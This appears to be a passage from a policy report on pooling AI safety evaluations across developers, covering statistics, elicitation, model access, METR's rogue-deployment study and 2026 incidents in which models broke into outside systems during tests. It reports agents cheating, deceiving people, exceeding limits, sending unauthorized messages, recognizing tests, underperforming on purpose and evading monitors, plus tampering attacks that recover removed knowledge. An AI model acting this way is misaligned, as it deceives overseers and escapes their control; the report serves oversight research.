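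The model's rank also depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview at 11.3 hours, but it would be far ahead of both at 270 hours. If METR had used one rule for OpenAI's model and another evaluator had used a different rule for Anthropic's, the results could have differed more than twentyfold because of the scoring alone.

Record-level data would solve some of these problems. With a record of every attempt, an analyst could apply one rule for what counts as cheating to all the developers' results and count attempts the same way, just as an FDA analyst can apply one cut-off date for side effects. But if one developer tested its model on biology questions and another on laboratory planning, or if one tested a checkpoint it never released, better records would not make the results comparable, and someone would have to run new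 tests.

### Attempts at a common format

Inspect, the testing software that AISI made freely available in April 2024, provides the closest thing AI testing has to a common data format. Each time someone runs a test, Inspect saves a log of the task, the model and the settings, along with the full exchange, the score and the number of tokens for each attempt. The log therefore works as both a table of records and a codebook. AISI has since released dozens of ready-made tests and tools for searching the logs.

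Logs in the same format are easy to load into one table, but whoever runs the tests in Inspect still has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as cheating. Inspect also records the name the tester used to access the model, and a developer may change the model without changing that name. Developers do not have to use Inspect or send its logs to a government.

STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers what developers publish about their tests, starting with tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they scored the answers, which version of the model they tested and with what tools, and how uncertain the result is. Readers could use this information to tell whether two published figures are comparable, but STREAM does not supply the records needed to recalculate figures that aren't.

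The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organizations, drew up AEF-1 to set minimum terms for outside evaluators' independence, access to models and freedom to report what they find. AEF-1 could make access less uneven between developers, which would help analysts pool the results, but it does not specify a format for those results.

Governments have also tried to agree on methods. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The three institutes belong to a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members ran a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, published points of consensus and open questions in February 2026, and met again in Seoul that July, according to AISI. So far this work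 has produced shared advice but no format that members must use.

AI testing also has no shared terminology like MedDRA. AISI and METR define cheating differently, so it is not safe to compare a rate from one with a rate from the other.

### What ten attempts can show

Suppose an institute has solved all these problems and given every model the same range under the same conditions. It still has to decide whether a difference between two results is larger than chance would explain. These are the results for The Last Ones, with exact 95% intervals for the true success rate:

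| Model | Attempts solved | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Most reliable model in the joint assessment | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5, but their intervals mostly overlap. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so the results do not show that either is better. The gap between Kimi K3 and the most reliable model is stronger evidence of a real difference, since chance would produce one that large only about 2% of the time.

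More attempts would make it easier to tell models apart. An institute needs about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 84 attempts at that price would cost about $7,100. Time can be a bigger obstacle than money, because GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Doing 42 runs of that length in a row would take about 75 days, so the institute would have to run many at once.

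An institute can also learn more from each attempt by recording how far the model got. An attempt that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 3 both count as failures, but they are evidence of very different levels of ability. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is therefore more informative than its single success.

Repeating the same tasks has limits, however. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 25 tasks and succeeds half the time overall. If the 250 attempts were independent, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) would be about 3 percentage points. But the model may nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others. If its success rates on the 25 tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 40 ÷ √25, or 8 points. AISI used this more cautious calculation in its Trends Report because it wanted to know how the model would do on other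 tasks of the same kind.

### Five developers are a small sample

Pooling seems most attractive when failures are rare. If a safeguard holds in all of 300 attempts, its true failure rate is probably below about 1%. (The usual shortcut divides 3 by the number of attempts to get the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval.) If five developers' safeguards each hold in 300 attempts, the same shortcut applied to all 1,500 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.2%.

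The lower figure, 0.2%, is correct only if all five safeguards have the same failure rate. If four never fail and the fifth fails 0.8% of the time, there is about a 9% chance that the fifth will show no failures in 300 attempts. The institute would then announce a limit of 0.2% even though one developer's safeguard fails four times as often. Without some reason to think the rates are equal, the institute can say only that each is probably below about 1%.

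When developers' failure rates clearly differ, statisticians often use a random-effects model, which treats each rate as one draw from a wider range of possible rates. Suppose an institute tests five developers' models so many times that it knows each failure rate almost exactly. The rates are 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 22%, so the average is 10% and the standard deviation is 7.1 points. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the average.

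For a large sample, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. With only five developers, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the correct multiplier is 2.78. The interval for the average then runs from about 1% to 19% instead of 4% to 16%, and more attempts with the same five models would not narrow it.

A government may care more about a developer it has not yet tested. The range for a sixth developer's rate has to allow for differences between companies as well as uncertainty in the average. In this example it runs from zero to about 32%, which is too wide to be of much use. If only the five tested developers matter, the government can just publish their rates, and knowing which developer has the 22% rate is more useful than knowing the average.

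Counting models instead of developers makes the sample look larger than it is. A developer often reuses data, training methods and safeguards from one version to the next, so the versions tend to have the same faults. Testing the 30 or so models in AISI's Trends Report therefore probably reveals much less about the industry than testing 30 unrelated models would. AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical tool for layered data such as models grouped by developer, but no statistical tool can show how models behave if their developers are missing from the data.

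The cheating rates, for example, average 11% across the five models, and treating the models as independent gives an interval from about 8% to 14%. But all three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models, as one would expect if the rate depends on how a company trains its models. Averaging by company leaves only two observations, 12.7% for OpenAI and 8.5% for Anthropic. The multiplier on the standard error then rises to 12.7, and the interval runs from below zero to about 38%, which is so wide that it gives almost no information about the typical developer. Adding one model from a third developer would cut the multiplier to 4.3, but adding ten more from OpenAI and Anthropic would leave it unchanged.

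## Bringing out what each model can do: time and depth of access

Even when every model gets the same test, weak elicitation can make one of them look less capable than it is, so a low score may only reflect a problem with the test.

Mundane problems often keep a test from showing what a model can do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists missing tools, conflicting instructions, needless refusals and scoring rules too rigid to accept a good answer. It also warns that small changes to the prompts, the software around the model or the token limit can easily reverse a reported result.

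### How testers draw out an ability

Elicitation consists largely of removing these obstacles one at a time. The order matters, because a tester will learn very little by refining prompts for a model that still refuses every request.

Suppose an institute tests developer A's model on a set of practice cyberattacks. On the first day the model completes 4% of them, mostly because it refuses to try. Developer A supplies a helpful-only version, and the rate rises to 10%. The testers then read the model's chain of thought in the failed attempts and find that it often had a workable plan but lacked the software tools to carry it out. They install them, and by the end of the fourth day the rate is 20%.

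Progress then slows. The testers rewrite the instructions, adjust settings such as how much the model's answers vary from run to run, and add ready-made software that helps the model keep track of a long task. They repeat every task to check that each gain is more than luck. After three weeks the rate is 36%.

If the developer allows it, the testers can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on chosen examples. They may also be able to inspect its internal values or alter them while it runs.

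| Step | Rough time | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove refusals | Hours, if the developer supplies a helpful-only model | Black-box |
| Read the model's reasoning | Days | Black-box, if the developer shares the chain of thought |
| Supply tools | Days for standard tools, weeks for custom software | Black-box |
| Adjust prompts and settings | One to two weeks | Black-box for prompts, grey-box for some settings |
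| Repeat runs | Days, or weeks if each run is very long | Black-box |
| Fine-tune the model | Weeks, or less with the developer's own set-up | Grey-box |
| Inspect and alter internal values | Several weeks | White-box for full access |

These times are estimates, based partly on how AISI planned its work in its first year. It allowed a few days for automated tests, one to two weeks for tests with tailored elicitation, and several weeks for the most intensive work. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build custom software or rerun tests that failed.

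Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on 50 tasks, its score on those tasks will be too high. AISI therefore uses one set of tasks for elicitation and another for the final score.

Testers also have to decide whether to measure a model's average performance or its best. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that only the average requires a large sample. To find the best, a tester can run a few tasks and step in when something irrelevant stops the model, such as a crashed server or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out software). Nobody could do this by hand for hundreds of tasks, and it makes models harder to compare because some get more help than others.

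### Two equal models with different scores

Suppose that developer B's model is exactly as capable as developer A's, but the institute receives it only four days before release. The testers run out of time after installing the tools.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Time for elicitation | Three weeks | Four days |
| Share of the ability brought out | Nine tenths | Half |
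| Measured success rate | 36% | 20% |

The true rate is what a skilled and patient outsider could get from the model. The institute sees only the last row, which shows a 16-percentage-point gap between the developers. Differences between the models cause none of that gap. If the government thought any model above 30% needed extra safeguards, it would conclude that only developer A's model needed them.

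More runs would make the mistake more convincing. With 1,000 attempts for each model, the 95% intervals would be about 33% to 39% for developer A and 18% to 22% for developer B, so the gap would seem very unlikely to be due to chance. Uneven elicitation can also hide a real difference. If developer B's model had a true rate of 72%, four days' work would bring out only 36%, and the two models would look equal.

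A short test is less of a problem when the institute is studying only one model. The institute can truthfully report that developer B's model succeeds at least 20% of the time, and that may be enough for a government to act on. But a government cannot tell from "at least 36%" and "at least 20%" which of two models is more capable, or whether they differ at all.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR, which found that on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one test set-up.

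The way an institute divides its time can make the problem worse. AISI planned to start with quick automated tests and do more intensive work only if the results were concerning or surprising. This is sensible when testing time is short, but a model that does badly at first because of weak elicitation will then get less elicitation than one that does well. AISI acknowledged that quick tests might miss dangerous abilities and said that how well they substitute for longer tests was an open question. It also asked how unequal effort across models would affect comparisons between them.

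Dated records can partly correct for differences in access time, because they let evaluators compare models after the same number of days. Developer A's model also scored 20% after four days, so a comparison at that point would show no difference. Analysts of drug trials make similar comparisons when trials differ in length.

Even with equal time, though, evaluators may not elicit each model's abilities equally well, because a prompt that works well for one developer's model may do little for another's. The trend in the scores also helps show how close each model came to its limit. A score that barely moved in the final week is probably close to the limit. Developer B's score doubled just before time ran out, so it was probably still well short of what the model could do.

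Developers know best how to get good results from their own models, so AISI has asked them to explain which elicitation techniques work. It has also asked for their test results, to check whether its own scores look too low. It writes and reviews its tests before a model arrives, which leaves more of the testing period for elicitation. It also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but had not settled how similar the two would need to be.

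### What prompts leave hidden

Extra time may not be enough if the testers can only send the model prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case against relying on such "black-box" tests. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they can prove that a model can give harmful answers but not that it never will.

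With white-box access, testers can also use the model's internal signals to calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a harmful answer, whereas black-box testers often have to search by trial and error. They can test the safety filters separately from the model, and they can fine-tune the model to look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Finding settings that make fine-tuning work can take a developer weeks or months, so Casper and colleagues recommend that developers share their code and settings with evaluators.

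Their paper reviews other people's research. A year later, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the difference directly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to train copies of a small version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 to forget dangerous biology. They saved versions at several points in training and added one ready-made model, which gave them 65 models in total.

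They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it or altering its internal values. The test consisted of multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 25%. These are the results for the original model and for three of the eight methods:

| Model | Score at first | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model |
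| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting did best at removing the dangerous knowledge while leaving other abilities intact. A tester limited to prompts would have found that the model did little better than guessing, but changing the model recovered nearly all the knowledge. Tamper attack resistance held up much better against such changes, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

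The effect on a pool is the same as in the example of developers A and B. If two developers released identical copies of the model with representation rerouting, and only one let the institute change its copy, the institute would record 66% for one and 28% for the other.

The fine-tuning took at most 128 examples. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The fine-tuning may have taught the models biology again, since the examples came from biology papers. But for six of the eight methods, a single training step with 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Because 64 examples are very little to learn a subject from, most of the knowledge was probably still there.

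The experiment may exaggerate how much prompts miss in leading models. All 65 models came from one small model, and the researchers had suppressed the knowledge they were looking for. In the original model, where they had suppressed nothing, the best prompt attack did slightly better than the best change to the model. Stephen Casper is an author of all three main works cited here in favour of deeper access, including the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so the three are not independent.

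### Models that recognize a test or underperform

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The model had rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but it may have behaved well because it recognized them as tests. If one developer's models are better at recognizing tests than another's, they may look safer in pooled results for that reason alone.

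*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reviews experiments on models that perform below their ability. In one, researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the full ability. Other researchers added random noise to a model's weights. This normally makes a model worse, but it raised the scores of underperforming models. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance more than the ability, though the effect may be weaker on harder tests.

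Both techniques require changing the model, so a tester with black-box access cannot use either. But the researchers built the password into their models on purpose, so the results provide little evidence of how often leading models underperform without such training. AISI searched its past test records and found no stated intention to underperform.

### Where black-box tests hold up

Black-box tests have advantages of their own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and notes that the results show how the system would behave in practice. The same test also works on any model, which is particularly useful for pooling because two developers' models can answer the same question even if their internal values have nothing in common.

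Casper and colleagues accept that several black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the best methods available. When a prompt succeeds, the result is valid regardless of what else the tester could see. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and also having the weights would not have made that finding stronger. Deeper access matters most when a tester finds no weakness and wants to know whether one exists.

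A result from a fine-tuned model can also overstate the immediate danger. Customers usually cannot change the weights of a closed model, so an ability that appears only after fine-tuning may be out of their reach unless someone steals the model or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Che and colleagues argue that such results are still useful because they help predict how a model will respond to prompt attacks nobody has tried yet. When they added results from altered models to results from prompts, the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases rose from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison, a fairly small improvement. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as private prompt attacks from AISI on 60 of the 65 models.

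### Security and staff time

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it could expose their models to theft or misuse. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. Part of their matrix looks like this:

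| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send requests and read the answers | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Read the weights and other internal values | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Change the model | Medium | High | High |

Overall, they considered the power to change a model the riskiest kind of access, and sending requests and seeing evaluation results the least risky. Even the least risky kinds carry some risk, since a competitor can, for example, collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy. Sharing a model with outsiders also led to a serious leak in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

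Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative because the ratings rest largely on expert judgment and few incidents have been reported publicly. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project. The ratings also apply to private evaluators and independent researchers, and a government institute may be better protected than these groups. AISI, for example, uses code names for developers and tests, and gives each group of staff only the information it needs.

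Developers can reduce many of these risks without refusing access. Tampering is much less of a danger if evaluators work on a separate copy that never reaches the public. For tests that need a model's internal values, Casper and colleagues describe a system in which evaluators write their test on a mock model and send it to the developer, who runs it on the real one and returns the results. The weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer still has to check the results before releasing them, because someone could use certain internal values to reconstruct the weights.

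Such tests can also be run in secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that can keep both sides' information confidential. But Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Evaluators who work at the developer's offices need no such tools. International nuclear inspectors already visit the facilities they check, but for AI evaluators, travel would use up part of a short testing period.

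Some developers may have few people with the experience to run these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers use standard terms to shorten negotiations and appoint one person to deal with evaluators. Some forms of deeper access can also save time. For example, evaluators who can see the probability of each possible answer need fewer runs to estimate how often the model would give a dangerous one. In general, though, evaluators need more time to make use of deeper access, so a developer that allows white-box testing for only four days accepts most of the security risk for little of the benefit.

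## Explaining a shared risk: training information and internal test results

With enough time and access, an institute may find that several developers' models have the same fault. It still won't know why they share it, or how often it appeared in versions and tests the institute never saw. Information about how the developers trained their models can help explain the fault, and their internal evaluations can show how common it is. People who call for more openness tend to ask for both, but one can't substitute for the other.

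The FDA has both kinds of information about drugs. When it finds the same harm in trials of three companies' drugs, it can look up what the drugs contain and what doses patients took. If all three drugs block the same protein, and the harm is more common at higher doses, blocking that protein is a likely cause. The FDA needs the companies' full lists of trials and patients to work out how often the harm occurs.

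### What training information can explain

Models from rival developers may fail in the same way because they learned from the same web pages or from data that one supplier sold to several companies, or because their developers used similar training methods. A developer may also have trained its model on answers from another company's model, a practice called distillation, and copied a fault along with the skills it wanted.

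The right response depends on the cause. If the fault came from a public dataset, other models trained on that dataset may have it too, even if nobody has tested them. If several developers copied the fault from one model, correcting that model would not correct theirs.

| Information | What it could reveal about a shared fault | Does an analyst need the raw data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training methods | Whether the affected models all had the same kind of training | No |
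| Reward design | Whether training rewarded the fault or something close to it | No, though examples of scored attempts would help |
| Hazardous topics filtered out | Whether an ability survived an attempt to remove it | Rarely |
| Other models used in training | Whether one model passed its fault to others | No |
| Data suppliers and public datasets | Whether the affected developers used the same material | A list at first, then perhaps a search for particular documents |

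In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward design matters because the model may learn to cheat if cheating scores as well as honest success.

OpenAI found signs of this after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal tests in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a search of the records from a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Complex forms of cheating became more frequent during the run, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorized messages between agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) also became more frequent. OpenAI believes the messages began because it had trained models to work in groups, and the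 models carried the habit over to tasks they should have done alone.

A fault that grows during training is a little like a side effect that grows with the dose, but OpenAI reports no comparison with an otherwise identical run without the rewards. It says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in July.

An analyst could use OpenAI's account to ask other developers whether they train models to work in groups, and whether their training ever rewards a model for admitting that it can't do a task. (OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.) A developer could answer these questions in a page or two without handing over any data.

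With so few developers, though, some facts about training may match the fault by chance. Suppose two of five developers' models share a fault, and an analyst compares 20 yes-or-no facts about how each developer trained its model. If every answer were a coin toss, there would be a 47% chance that at least one fact was true of exactly those two developers. A match should therefore be tested by experiment. A developer can train two small models that differ only in the suspected feature and see whether only one develops the fault.

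The raw data would add less than one might expect. Training sets are far too large for anyone to read, so an analyst would have to search for something specific. The developer could run that search and report the counts, as antidepressant manufacturers did when they searched their own files for FDA in 2006. An institute would want to check some of the searches itself, perhaps at the developer's offices, in case the developer had searched carelessly. The raw data is hardest to replace when nobody knows what to search for, for example if an outsider has secretly planted material on public web pages to make models misbehave.

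### What internal evaluations add

To calculate a failure rate, an analyst has to divide the number of failures by the number of chances to fail. Published results seldom include the number of chances, because developers don't publish every version they trained, every test they ran or every failure they found.

Suppose a developer trains 12 versions of a model and finds the same dangerous fault in four of them. It corrects or abandons those four and releases three sound versions. An outsider who tests the released versions will correctly find that none has the fault, but the developer's training method produced it a third of the time. If four other developers use the same method and test less carefully, one of them may well release a faulty model. An outsider could have foreseen that risk only by seeing the first developer's internal results.

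Unreleased models can also change an estimate of how fast a company is progressing. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR saw three unreleased models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

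In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi puts the previous estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, at about 1.7. He argues that someone who looked only at public models could have explained the results as a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, so the internal models were more useful as evidence against the single-jump explanation than for refining the figure.

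METR also used non-public information to check Anthropic's judgment about the models it had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### METR's study of four developers

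METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combines internal evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit, assessed whether the AI agents these companies were using internally between February 16 and March 16 could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four.

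METR organized its evidence around means, motive and opportunity. This table combines its conclusions with details from METR's *Progress Report* (2026):

| | Main evidence | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, companies' information about internal use | Agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
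| Motive | Public and privately reported incidents, cheating in METR's tests, incentives created by training | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits |
| Opportunity | Information about monitoring, tests of how far models depend on written reasoning, an attempt to defeat one company's monitors | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them |

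METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a high-priority effort to shut it down. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Having several companies helped most with the evidence about motive, because similar incidents at more than one company are unlikely to come from something odd in a single company's training. But METR depended on the companies to tell it about private incidents, and an analyst can't calculate a rate from a list of incidents without also knowing how many times the agents ran.

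METR also used training information without needing the raw data. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This matters because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. Information about the models' design also showed that none of the four companies' best models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it out. From these few facts about each company, METR concluded that monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work for all four.

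One part of the evidence came only from Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent weeks acting as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The other three companies' monitors may be better or worse.

### What METR agreed to leave out

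The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, and METR considered this an improvement on its earlier arrangements. But METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it describes several concessions.

Any company that had not yet approved the use of its non-public information could leave without the public finding out. Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but not whether a fifth, perhaps with more worrying agents, dropped out.

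Companies could redact or anonymize their information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. It left out some interesting supporting details without noting the redaction. METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to their comments.

METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' models or safety practices. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions.

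These concessions limit what a government can do with the finding. METR can tell from its private reports which companies' agents concerned it most, but a government with only the public report cannot tell whether all four companies have weak monitoring or one is much worse than the rest. The government can use the finding to justify supervising the industry more closely, but not to decide which company to supervise first.

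The study's coverage also differs from that of CAISI's agreements, which include Microsoft and xAI but not Meta.

### Deeper access and more redactions

METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary even between one evaluator and one developer:

| METR's work in 2026 | Companies | What METR saw | The companies' control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study of rogue deployments, covering February and March | Four | Best internal models, their raw reasoning, other non-public information | Could redact their own information or leave |
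| Review of a section on misalignment, October | Anthropic | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or veto the review, but did neither |
| Study of AI's effect on research speed, November | Anthropic | Test scores for unreleased models, staff interviews, other internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

The October review was under the tightest legal control, yet nothing was redacted from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The evaluators probably had less to redact because they had seen less.

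In the November study, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would give competitors "a roadmap", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

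Details of training methods are among the most useful evidence for explaining a shared fault, but they are also what a competitor would most like to copy. A competitor would learn much less from the number of versions a developer trained or the number of tests that failed. A developer might therefore agree to provide these counts even if it refused to explain its training.

However, an analyst does not need all of this information to be public. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to training processes, internal records and staff. The auditors would publish a redacted report and could give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator that received full reports on several developers could compare their training methods without revealing them to rivals. METR's November study covered only Anthropic, so even an unredacted copy would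 not be enough for that comparison.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 make it possible to check what internal records would have added. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reached real outside systems during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes these incidents to one underlying problem, a test environment's unintended connection to the internet. OpenAI models also reached outside systems during the company's own tests and during a test by UK AISI.

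| Developer and test | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 |
| Anthropic, three other incidents in Irregular's tests | From April | July 23 to 24 | July 30 |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | End of July | September 18 |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | May | July 29 | August 4 |
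| Meta, Irregular's tests | May | Late July | August 5 |
| OpenAI, its own tests (Hugging Face) | July | July 20 | July 21 |
| OpenAI, UK AISI's test | From July 25 | August 3 | August 4 |

The May dates for OpenAI and Meta come from Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), which places the incidents at all four companies in May. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of its three incidents to April, so the dates for OpenAI and Meta may also be slightly wrong. The date of Meta's disclosure comes from Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

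The companies also differed in what they told the public. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their incidents in Irregular's tests themselves. Google told the three companies its model had affected, but did not think it had to tell the public because the model had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose another case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites, until Reuters reported it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

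Irregular was the only organization with a direct view of all four companies' incidents in its tests. It told OpenAI that other developers had had related incidents (OpenAI, 2026). But on August 7 it would not say publicly whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had timed its account to follow its customers' statements. As a contractor to rival companies, it had commercial reasons to let each one describe its own incidents.

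The contractor's name explained the pattern better than any training information could have. Constantin points out that if four developers had separately lost control of their models, that would suggest something about the models, whereas one faulty test environment is a problem with a supplier. Training might still explain why some models stopped once they recognized that a target was real, while others carried on.

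The public accounts leave some uncertainty about how many incidents the common cause explains. Irregular says the problem began with a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three July disclosures involved a different scenario. An analyst with the records of every test could resolve this by counting the incidents in each scenario.

### When someone could have seen the pattern

Suppose a government body had wanted to know whether the same contractor's tests were causing trouble at more than one developer. The answer depends on what it received:

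| What the body receives | First sign of two affected developers | All four affected developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public statements | August 4 | September 18 |
| A report as soon as a developer learns of an incident | July 29 | About the end of July |
| Every test record, with a perfect search | May | May |

Immediate reports would have revealed the full pattern about seven weeks before the public learned of it. But the first sign would have come only six days earlier, when some of the incidents were already about three months old, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed.

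The last row optimistically assumes that the body would have found the incidents in the records. Anthropic had its own records from April onwards but did not search them for this problem until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into an outside system, or about 1 in 23,500.

A government would have faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. If its software caught all six incidents but wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs, staff would have about 1,410 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that would take one person roughly six weeks. The false alarm rate could easily be higher, because Irregular found that existing monitors flag much of the hacking that a model is supposed to do in a cyber test. The incidents also tended to happen late in very long runs.

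Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found all three incidents by the next day. Before that, it had no reason to search. OpenAI might have supplied one earlier. A team there noticed an agent gaining forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp how serious it was.

If a government body had received the May observation and asked every developer to search for similar cases, it might have found Anthropic's and Google's incidents in early June, about seven weeks before Anthropic did. This assumes that the body would have recognized the importance of an observation that OpenAI's own staff underestimated. An outside analyst might be more likely to recognize it after receiving similar reports from two companies, but in late May there was probably only one report.

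A quick search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts that included the January incident. According to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the contractor Irregular. If someone had noticed the January incident at the time, Irregular might have checked its other tests and prevented the incidents in April and May.

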